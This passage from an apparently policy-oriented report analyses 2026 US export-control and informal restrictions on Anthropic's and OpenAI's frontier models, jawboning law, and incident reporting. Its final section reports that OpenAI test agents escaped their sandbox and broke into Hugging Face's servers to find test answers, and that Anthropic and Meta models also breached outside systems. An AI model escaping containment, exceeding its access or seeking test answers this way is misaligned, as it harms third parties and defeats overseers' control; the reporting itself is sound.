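A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't fully explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. One possible reason is that the two share an underlying model. Another is concern about the partner list. An unnamed source told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the government had never raised this (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The June 26 letter readmitted US institutions and left foreign partners waiting, which suggests a concern about who had access but falls well short of proving it.

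The dispute was partly about which risks justify control, which no test of Fable 5 could settle. Hoefer distinguishes between judging a model by what it adds to the tools an adversary already has and judging it only by whether it has a dangerous capability. Amazon's finding looks minor by the first standard. The administration has a better case by the second, since Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, and any hole in Fable 5's safeguards might be a sign of larger ones. But by that standard it is hard to explain why the controls ended on June 30, when the underlying model was as capable as it had been on June 12 and Anthropic still could not promise that nobody would find another jailbreak.

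## Whether export-control law reaches access to a model

The June 12 directive treated a foreigner's use of a hosted AI model as an export. No court has ruled on that interpretation, and for more than a decade the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies that a foreigner's use of cloud software was not an export. The government has a fairly good case for controlling which foreign engineers at Anthropic can handle model weights, but a weak case for cutting off ordinary customers.

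### How an is-informed letter works

Many export controls apply to items on a public list, which an exporter can check to see whether a product needs a licence for a given country. An is-informed letter adds a licence requirement for one company without changing the list, usually because the item might reach a dangerous user. BIS does not have to invite public comment beforehand. Because BIS keeps these letters confidential, a rival with a similar product may not know about the concern and can keep selling it.

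Before 2026, BIS used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters dealt with particular customers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and broader public restrictions often followed. The goods were physical, so shipping them to China was clearly an export.

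The power to send these letters comes from several clauses in the Export Administration Regulations. One clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) covers only certain listed items, including some cameras, going to specified users. Lutnick used a broader clause, section 744.22(b), which covers any item subject to the regulations if it poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in certain countries. He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the law behind the regulations, which deals with emerging technology.

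How well these provisions support the directive depends on the user. The directive would have covered an Indian engineer in San Francisco who works directly with Anthropic's weights, a Canadian programmer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 over the internet, and a Chinese student in Chicago with an ordinary account, because none of them is a US citizen or permanent resident.

| Question | Engineer in San Francisco | Programmer in Toronto | Student in Chicago |
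|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person receive? | The weights | Answers | Answers |
| Is that controlled technology? | Probably | Rarely, if ever | Rarely, if ever |
| Is there an export? | Yes, a deemed export to India | Not of the model, on BIS's past view | Not of the model, on BIS's past view |
| Is there a link to military intelligence in a listed country? | Not without further evidence | Not without further evidence | Chinese citizenship, which proves little by itself |

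### Whether a model is controlled technology

Rozenshtein argues that weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put some weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but this doesn't settle whether export law reaches weights, because section 744.22 also covers unlisted items.

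Lutnick's letter restricted the two "models" without singling out their weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this is a first if the controlled item is the model itself. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter identifies no such item. The government could instead classify a model as software, but that would weaken its case against the student in Chicago. Only the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a deemed export, and a model's weights are not source code in the usual sense.

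In the text published by FindLaw, Section 4817 lets the Secretary control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", including by informing a single company. This creates a further problem, because subsection (a) requires several departments to identify the technology together and to allow a period for public comment. The departments must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American development and whether the control would work.

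There is no sign that officials did this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and they could hardly have done it in the three days between the launch and the letter. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it.

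The government's best answer is that the section expressly allows "interim controls", which would be of little use in an emergency if officials had to wait for public comments. The ordinary process is slow, and BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" partly because the sorting had delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. But the section's wording goes against the government, because even interim controls apply to technology that officials have already identified. An interim control makes sense as a stopgap between identification and a published regulation.

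By citing section 4817, Lutnick also gave challengers an argument they would not otherwise have had. Controls imposed under that section are subject to the exceptions in IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, including the one for informational materials. If a court agreed that Fable 5 is informational material, the government would have to rely instead on section 744.22, whose text contains no such exception.

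Published software falls outside the regulations, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic. The argument is much stronger for a developer that publishes its weights. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them received a copy, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the main objection to the directive, which is that customers never receive the model, because Anthropic can hardly have published a model to people who never received it.

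### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only an answer. In the Toronto programmer's case, the government has to show that this exchange sends the model, or some other controlled technology, out of the country. In the Chicago student's case, nothing has to cross a border, but the government has to show a release of technology inside the United States.

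The engineer's case is much simpler, because someone who can open and study the weights clearly has access to the technology. This applies only to employees who handle the weights. A foreign employee in Anthropic's sales department who only types questions into Fable 5 is in much the same position as the student.

BIS's earlier guidance favours the customers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology, so "theoretical or potential access" is not enough.

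BIS had not withdrawn the opinions or amended the definition of a release when Lutnick sent the letter. A company reading the published rules on June 11 would have had good reason to think it could serve foreign customers without a licence. However, an advisory opinion is weaker than a regulation, and an agency can change its position.

The government's most obvious reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, the government can argue that access amounts to a slow release of the model.

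The regulations' treatment of ordinary software counts against this argument. Programmers write source code, and computers run a converted version called object code. With effort, an engineer can work out much of the source code from the object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Object code is a working copy of the program, and the Chicago student receives much less than that. The comparison helps the Toronto programmer less, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

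Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks. The risk of distillation might justify limits on heavy users, or on accounts with links to foreign AI laboratories, but it is a poor reason to require a licence for a single question.

A second argument treats the model's answers as the technology, which avoids the problem of release. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations' definition of technology could cover information needed to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave the Toronto programmer the missing part of such a tool, that answer might be a controlled export even though the model never left Anthropic's servers. The user receives the answer, so the 2016 rule would not be an obstacle once the model had produced it.

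This argument is better, but it supports a much narrower order. Most answers don't involve controlled items, and on June 12 the answers that worried officials did not yet exist. To justify blocking every answer in advance, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic's later tests, in which older models found the same flaws that Fable 5 did, make that harder to show. The letter also restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs.

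### Whether a military-intelligence rule can cover every foreigner

Section 744.22 covers a small group of users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds countries in two other groups. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Other government intelligence agencies fall under a different section.

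The definition of a "military-intelligence end use" is also narrow. It covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of one of these organisations, so breaking into a bank with Mythos 5 might not qualify. But the government can also rely on the user's identity, and the GRU would be a prohibited user whatever it wanted the model for.

The government's best argument is that the section lets BIS require licences both for exports going directly to the listed countries and where there is a risk of "diversion". A Chinese military agency could open an account through a company in Canada, for example, so a rule limited to customers in China would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

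That might justify a licence for suspicious customers in Canada, but it doesn't explain why every Canadian needed one. The section allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", but Lutnick's requirement covered every export to every foreigner. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a sale to Russian military intelligence, but the same presumption would have applied to the programmer in Toronto. When Lutnick readmitted selected institutions on June 26, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Semafor. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* shows that he still described foreign employees' access as involving deemed exports, so the department kept its legal theory even as it relaxed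 the restriction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) also restricts some activities by Americans that support foreign military intelligence, even when nothing is exported. BIS might have used this narrower power to stop Anthropic from serving an account it linked to the GRU, without deciding whether answering a prompt is an export. That power would not have justified shutting out everyone else.

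### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the directive, the House voted to give BIS power over remote access because members thought the agency lacked clear authority. Their main concern was Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips but could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Representative Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said more cautiously that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

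The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, said the bill was aimed at users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text covers any foreign person. It could therefore apply to the programmer in Toronto, and even to the student in Chicago if the server were in another city.

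Under the bill, BIS would no longer have to call a model's answer a release, but it would still have to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, although the committees could not veto them. That requirement does not expressly cover letters to individual companies, so BIS might still be able to send such letters without telling Congress first.

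The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Critics of the directive treat the bill as evidence that in June BIS had no power over remote access. The bill is useful for showing how members understood the law, particularly because they spoke before anyone had a stake in the Anthropic dispute. But courts give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, and Congress may legislate to clarify an existing power as well as to create a new one. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they give BIS's own interpretation.

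### What a court could review

A company that thinks BIS has misread the law has fewer ways to challenge it than it would most agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to invite comment before making rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions, but 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts actions under ECRA from most of those provisions. The exemption was deliberate when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, since a 1979 export law had already shielded the Commerce Department from the same kind of review, as the National Academies note.

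A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Courts apply a demanding standard to claims of excess power when Congress has ruled out ordinary review, so a judge could find the evidence for the June 12 letter weak and still uphold it. The lack of a comment period under section 4817 would be a more promising basis for a challenge, because that requirement is part of ECRA and the exemption does not remove it.

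Legion Legaltech, which makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so its case resembled the Toronto programmer's. It said that it had built its product around Fable 5 and that the loss was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

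Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, and that the company had a contractual right to use the model (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. The government could have replied that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality. That reply would have been much weaker for the Canadian developers, because the directive covered them.

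The court never decided these questions. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on July 7 that Legion had withdrawn the case after the controls ended. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or due process. A later plaintiff could face the same timing problem, since restrictions that last eighteen days may end before a judge rules. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the dispute is likely to recur, and Lutnick's warning that he might restore the controls would help a plaintiff argue that this one is.

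BIS has suggested a wider use for its letters. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the voluntary procedure in the June executive order, according to S&P Global. Section 744.22 does not allow BIS to require a licence because a company refused a voluntary review. BIS would have to cite a risk involving foreign military intelligence, but with so little judicial review, a company would struggle to prove that its refusal was the real reason.

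## The request to limit GPT-5.6 and why companies comply

On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the June 12 directive, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies because the government had asked it to. The limit lasted thirteen days. OpenAI is not known to have received an export-control letter like Anthropic's, and officials did not publicly cite any legal power to require the limit.

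### From preview to general release

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had been showing them to officials for about a month, including at Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer.

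The request came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, both part of the White House. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). If Kevin Hassett's account of Mythos Preview is right, something similar happened in April.

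Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, Lutnick called after OpenAI had told senior officials about its plans for a limited release, and warned it not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. If so, doing what the two White House offices wanted did not satisfy Lutnick.

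During the preview, the chosen companies could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. They could also use them through Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI announced the public launch late on July 7. From July 9, anyone could use GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, Codex and GitHub Copilot, although Sol in ChatGPT required at least a Plus subscription, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

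OpenAI and the White House described the end of the preview differently. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, wrote that the Commerce Department had signed off on the launch, and OpenAI said it had received a green light. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right about the law, since the June executive order disclaims any licensing. But OpenAI acted as if it needed permission, and Lutnick reportedly wanted agencies to have "approved" the model.

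### OpenAI's post and Altman's memo

Altman explained the preview to OpenAI employees at a staff meeting on June 24 and in a memo the next day, and the press revealed both. OpenAI explained it in a public post on June 26. The accounts agree on most points but differ on who chose the customers.

| Subject | OpenAI's post | Altman's remarks to staff, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of customers | A small group whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government" | The government was "approving access customer by customer" |
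| Reason for agreeing | The best way to reach broader availability in the coming weeks | The best way to release the model widely as soon as possible |
| General release | "In the coming weeks" | Perhaps a "couple of weeks later" |
| View of the process | Should not become the "long-term default" | "Not our preferred long term model" |

The left-hand column comes from OpenAI's post *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and most of what is known about the memo comes from The Information. At a briefing on the day of the post, OpenAI executives said that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, although the post's wording would also fit a company that only told officials who its customers were. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the executives could not explain how officials reached their decisions.

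Altman also wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. He would hardly have written that if officials had only received a list, so the memo's description is probably more accurate.

### Why a request can work as an order

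A company deciding whether to refuse a request has to guess how officials will respond. Officials don't need to spell out a threat if the company knows their powers and has recently seen them used. When Lutnick called Altman, he had already sent Anthropic the export-control letter, on the same day that Dario Amodei asked for more time.

The timing is the main evidence that fear of a similar letter influenced OpenAI. No published account describes Lutnick mentioning export controls on the call. OpenAI had also been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost its models, so the letter can't explain why OpenAI began cooperating. It may explain why the company accepted much tighter limits than it had expected.

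The evidence about federal contracts is weaker. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon by March, when Altman called the blacklisting of Anthropic an "extremely scary precedent" (Basu, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Department Of War Blacklisting Anthropic Sets ‘Extremely Scary’*). He therefore knew what a supplier could lose in a dispute with the government. But nobody has reported that contracts came up in the talks about GPT-5.6.

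OpenAI also had investors to think about. Like Anthropic, it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, which gave it good reason to avoid a public fight with the Commerce Department. Delaying a release can also worry investors. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's restrictions "hugely bearish" for them. Still, a two-week delay with a likely end date would be easier to explain to investors than an open-ended ban. This motive is plausible but undocumented, and OpenAI may not have been in a hurry to go public, since The New York Times reported on June 25 that it was considering waiting until 2027.

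There is direct evidence that OpenAI wanted to influence the rules. In its post, OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework under the June order and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI later commented on a draft of that framework, an opportunity it might not have had if it had just defied the White House.

OpenAI was probably also worried about misuse. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in May, before the request, the company limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's June post cites uncertainty about Sol's abilities as one reason for the phased release. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the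 company also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the public launch. Part of the thirteen-day wait before general release might therefore have happened without the request. But concern about misuse does not explain why OpenAI let officials vet its customers, which it had not done in May and openly disliked.

### The arguments over staged access

Officials based the request on Sol's abilities. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model was "Mythos-like" and officials wanted to be sure it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's figures support the comparison, since Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. The agencies had not yet finished the review framework, so a small preview gave them time to test the model before criminals or foreign spies could use it.

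OpenAI replied that the process kept its best tools from cyber defenders and others. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" level in its own rules and judged it more useful for finding and fixing flaws than for carrying out attacks from start to finish.

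OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks. Its filters can pause an answer they flag as potentially dangerous while a larger model checks the conversation and either releases or withholds the answer. The company acknowledged that no test could cover every way of using the model.

Altman later gave the officials' side some support. On the day of the public launch, he said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and others, and he approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026). If the changes fixed weaknesses in the safeguards, the delay had some benefit. But Altman did not describe them, so it is impossible to tell whether they made the model safer or would have happened without the talks.

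The case for delaying Terra is much weaker. The preview limits covered all three versions, but OpenAI rated Terra's performance as similar to that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Withholding a cheaper model of about the same ability does little to stop attackers who can already use the older one. It is unclear whether officials insisted on including Terra and Luna or OpenAI found it simpler to launch the family together.

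The government can test a model before release without choosing who buys it. Vetting customers can keep a model from a company with links to a hostile state, but OpenAI could have done that vetting itself under published criteria. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or transparency. That seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 preview, though no official had the legal power to refuse a licence.

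### Competition and foreign users

Approving customers one at a time gives the chosen companies a head start over their rivals. A software company on the list could build and test products with Sol while a competitor had to wait. A company left out had nowhere to appeal. Because OpenAI did not name its partners and the government published no criteria, the company also could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it, or whether a competitor had got in.

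Thirteen days is probably too short for most companies to gain a lasting advantage. Using the same method for 90 days, the review period the White House considered in May, would do far more damage. It would also give companies a reason to seek the favour of officials, who could help a friendly firm or punish a critical one without leaving a written decision. There is no evidence that officials did either with GPT-5.6, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out because the list and the reasons are secret.

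The restrictions also affected competition between developers. When OpenAI's preview began, Fable 5 was still offline. That same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, so officials were vetting customers for the two companies' most capable models. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that laboratories advance quickly because they keep overtaking one another. A delay weakens that competition if a rival has to wait before it can release a competing model.

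Chinese developers faced no such wait. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier, warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, but this overstates the threat, since CAISI's July tests still found a clear gap. Chinese models can still win customers without being better. Their use had already surged because they were cheap, and uncertainty about access to American models gives customers another reason to switch.

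Foreign users had the least say. OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week, but it is unclear whether any got access before July 9. Unlike the June 12 directive, the request did not formally exclude people by nationality. A Canadian hospital that was not on the list was shut out just as an unlisted Ohio hospital was, but it had no senator to complain to and would have to rely on its own government to raise the matter with Washington. Even a short delay is a warning to foreign businesses choosing a model to build on that US officials may control their access to the next one.

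### The law of jawboning

Jawboning is when a government official presses a private party to do something the official may lack the power to order. The First Amendment allows officials to criticise and persuade, but forbids them to coerce someone into suppressing protected speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts admit the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear.

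The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place*. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but in its notices it asked for "cooperation" and usually mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police. One wholesaler, which received at least 35 notices, stopped selling the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops. A police officer usually came by after a notice to ask what the wholesaler had done.

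Rhode Island's highest court had thought the wholesaler was free to ignore the notices. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats," and held that the practice violated the Constitution. The justices also objected that the commission listed books without a prior hearing and that the state provided no way for a judge to review the decision.

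The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). According to the NRA, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that the NRA could sue on those allegations. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can also be coercive. Lakier (2026) argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that the ruling should end a long disagreement among lower courts about which informal acts count as censorship.

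OpenAI could reasonably argue that officials coerced it. Courts consider the official's authority, what the official communicated and how the other party reacted. The two White House offices had no power over OpenAI, but Lutnick could demand an export licence and had demanded one from a competitor twelve days before the call. What he communicated is harder to judge, because nobody has published his exact words and no account includes an explicit threat.

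OpenAI's reaction is evidence both that it complied voluntarily and that it complied under pressure. The company described its own position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But it also justified compliance as the "strongest path to broader availability", which makes little sense unless it expected that refusing would delay the release even longer. Jeffrey Kessler's July warning about the tools available to BIS would help OpenAI show that this fear was reasonable, although the warning came after the request.

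It would be much harder to prove that officials were trying to suppress protected speech. Judges have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. One of the first judges to consider the question doubted that they do, but TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that treating the answers as unprotected would let the government dictate what models may say. In April, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that a court order making OpenAI cut off a ChatGPT user would also raise a First Amendment issue, because people use the service to create their own speech. OpenAI could still choose to cut off the user.

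Even if a court accepted that GPT-5.6 produces protected speech, officials could answer that they were concerned about hacking, not opinions. A clearer case for a jawboning claim arose in 2025, when Missouri's attorney general threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with legal action. He complained that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. He was objecting to a viewpoint, and nothing reported about the GPT-5.6 request suggests that officials were doing the same.

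OpenAI's best reply would draw on the Rhode Island case. The state could lawfully restrict obscene books, but the commission's lists also included books that were not obscene, and there was no procedure to separate them. Similarly, limiting a whole model because some answers might help hackers also blocks a huge number of harmless ones. The argument is serious, but on the known facts OpenAI would more likely lose than win, because a judge would probably still see the preview as a short security measure aimed at a capability.

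### Why companies seldom sue

OpenAI would have had little to gain from suing even with a stronger case. The preview ended before a court would normally have decided anything, and the company would soon need the same officials to review its next model. On July 9, Altman predicted that the next review would go "much smoother". A lawsuit would also have forced OpenAI to argue that it had acted under threat, after telling the public that it had agreed voluntarily.

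Other organizations' experience gives companies little encouragement to sue. An appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, a year after the NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Anthropic sued the government in March, but only after the Pentagon had formally designated it a supply-chain risk. By then it had written decisions to challenge and much less goodwill to lose. When a request is made by phone, a judge may have no document to examine or order to cancel.

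In both Supreme Court cases, the party that sued was not the one officials had pressured. The publishers sued over the lists sent to their wholesaler, and the NRA sued over the warning to its insurers. The justices explained in 1963 that a distributor who loses a few titles seldom has enough at stake to sue, whereas a publisher may lose its whole investment in a book. The nearest equivalent for GPT-5.6 would be a business that officials had kept off the list. That business would have to learn that officials had rejected it and decide that thirteen days without the new model justified suing the federal government.

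## Oversight after release: incidents, reports and the White House accord

Once a model is running, US officials mostly depend on others to tell them when something goes wrong. In 2026 they heard about problems from developers, a developer's business partner and victims. No federal law sets a general deadline for an AI company to report that its model has broken into someone else's computers, so companies have largely chosen when to report.

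The fastest warning came from a partner, Amazon, whose finding about Claude Fable 5 reached the White House two days after the model's release. The Commerce Department acted the next day. The most serious known break-in of the year took much longer to come to light.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they escaped their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. A model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

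Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column gives the time from July 11, when the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | About 45 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
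| July 9 | Agents enter an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | 2 before |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| July 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | 10 |
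| July 23 | A White House official confirms that the President's technology adviser knows | 12 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full technical report | 46 |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces that it has notified dozens of other organisations | 76 |

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to July 9, which would add two days to each delay. With either start date, OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in but quick to announce it once it knew. Hugging Face was faster, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose models were responsible.

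The delay is much longer if counted from the first warning, which came about eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

It is unclear when the government found out. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, but the date is not known and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. OpenAI also told law enforcement and other authorities. A person familiar with the matter said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* that the company had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach, which would put the first contact around July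 20, nine days after the break-in. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by July 23, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

The timing is awkward for supporters of pre-release review. The June 27 alert came a day after OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, while officials were vetting customers for the model. The agents entered their first known outside system on July 9, the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale. A review of GPT-5.6 also could not have covered the internal model that did most of the damage. The procedure in the June executive order is timed backward from a planned release, and no release was planned for that model.

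The White House reacted far more mildly than it had to Fable 5 in June. An official said Kratsios was monitoring the situation, and Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. No export-control letter to OpenAI is known. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, both blamed the administration's closeness to the industry, according to *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

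A less cynical explanation is that withdrawing GPT-5.6 from the public would have done little about an unsafe internal test. OpenAI had run the test without the protections that customers' versions have, and it later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation. Still, the harm done can't explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly, since OpenAI's models had broken into another company, while the evidence against Fable 5 involved flaws that older models could also find.

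Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the company's August report, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents (Axios). The state subpoena is the firmest known legal step, because a company can ignore a request but must comply with a subpoena or contest it in court.

### Other incidents

Anthropic and Meta soon made similar disclosures. By August 6, Anthropic had reported that its models had broken into three companies' systems, and Meta had announced an incident of its own. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic's count was four by the end of September. In Anthropic's cases, Claude models had reached the internet from evaluation environments. Mascellino does not date the break-ins or their detection, so it is unclear how long these delays were.

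OpenAI kept finding more cases as it reviewed its models' past activity. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments, universities and public agencies. They included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of Education and Commerce, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The Commerce Department also tests OpenAI's models and can demand export licences for them. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations that need protection, so the public may hear of a case only if the victim chooses to speak.

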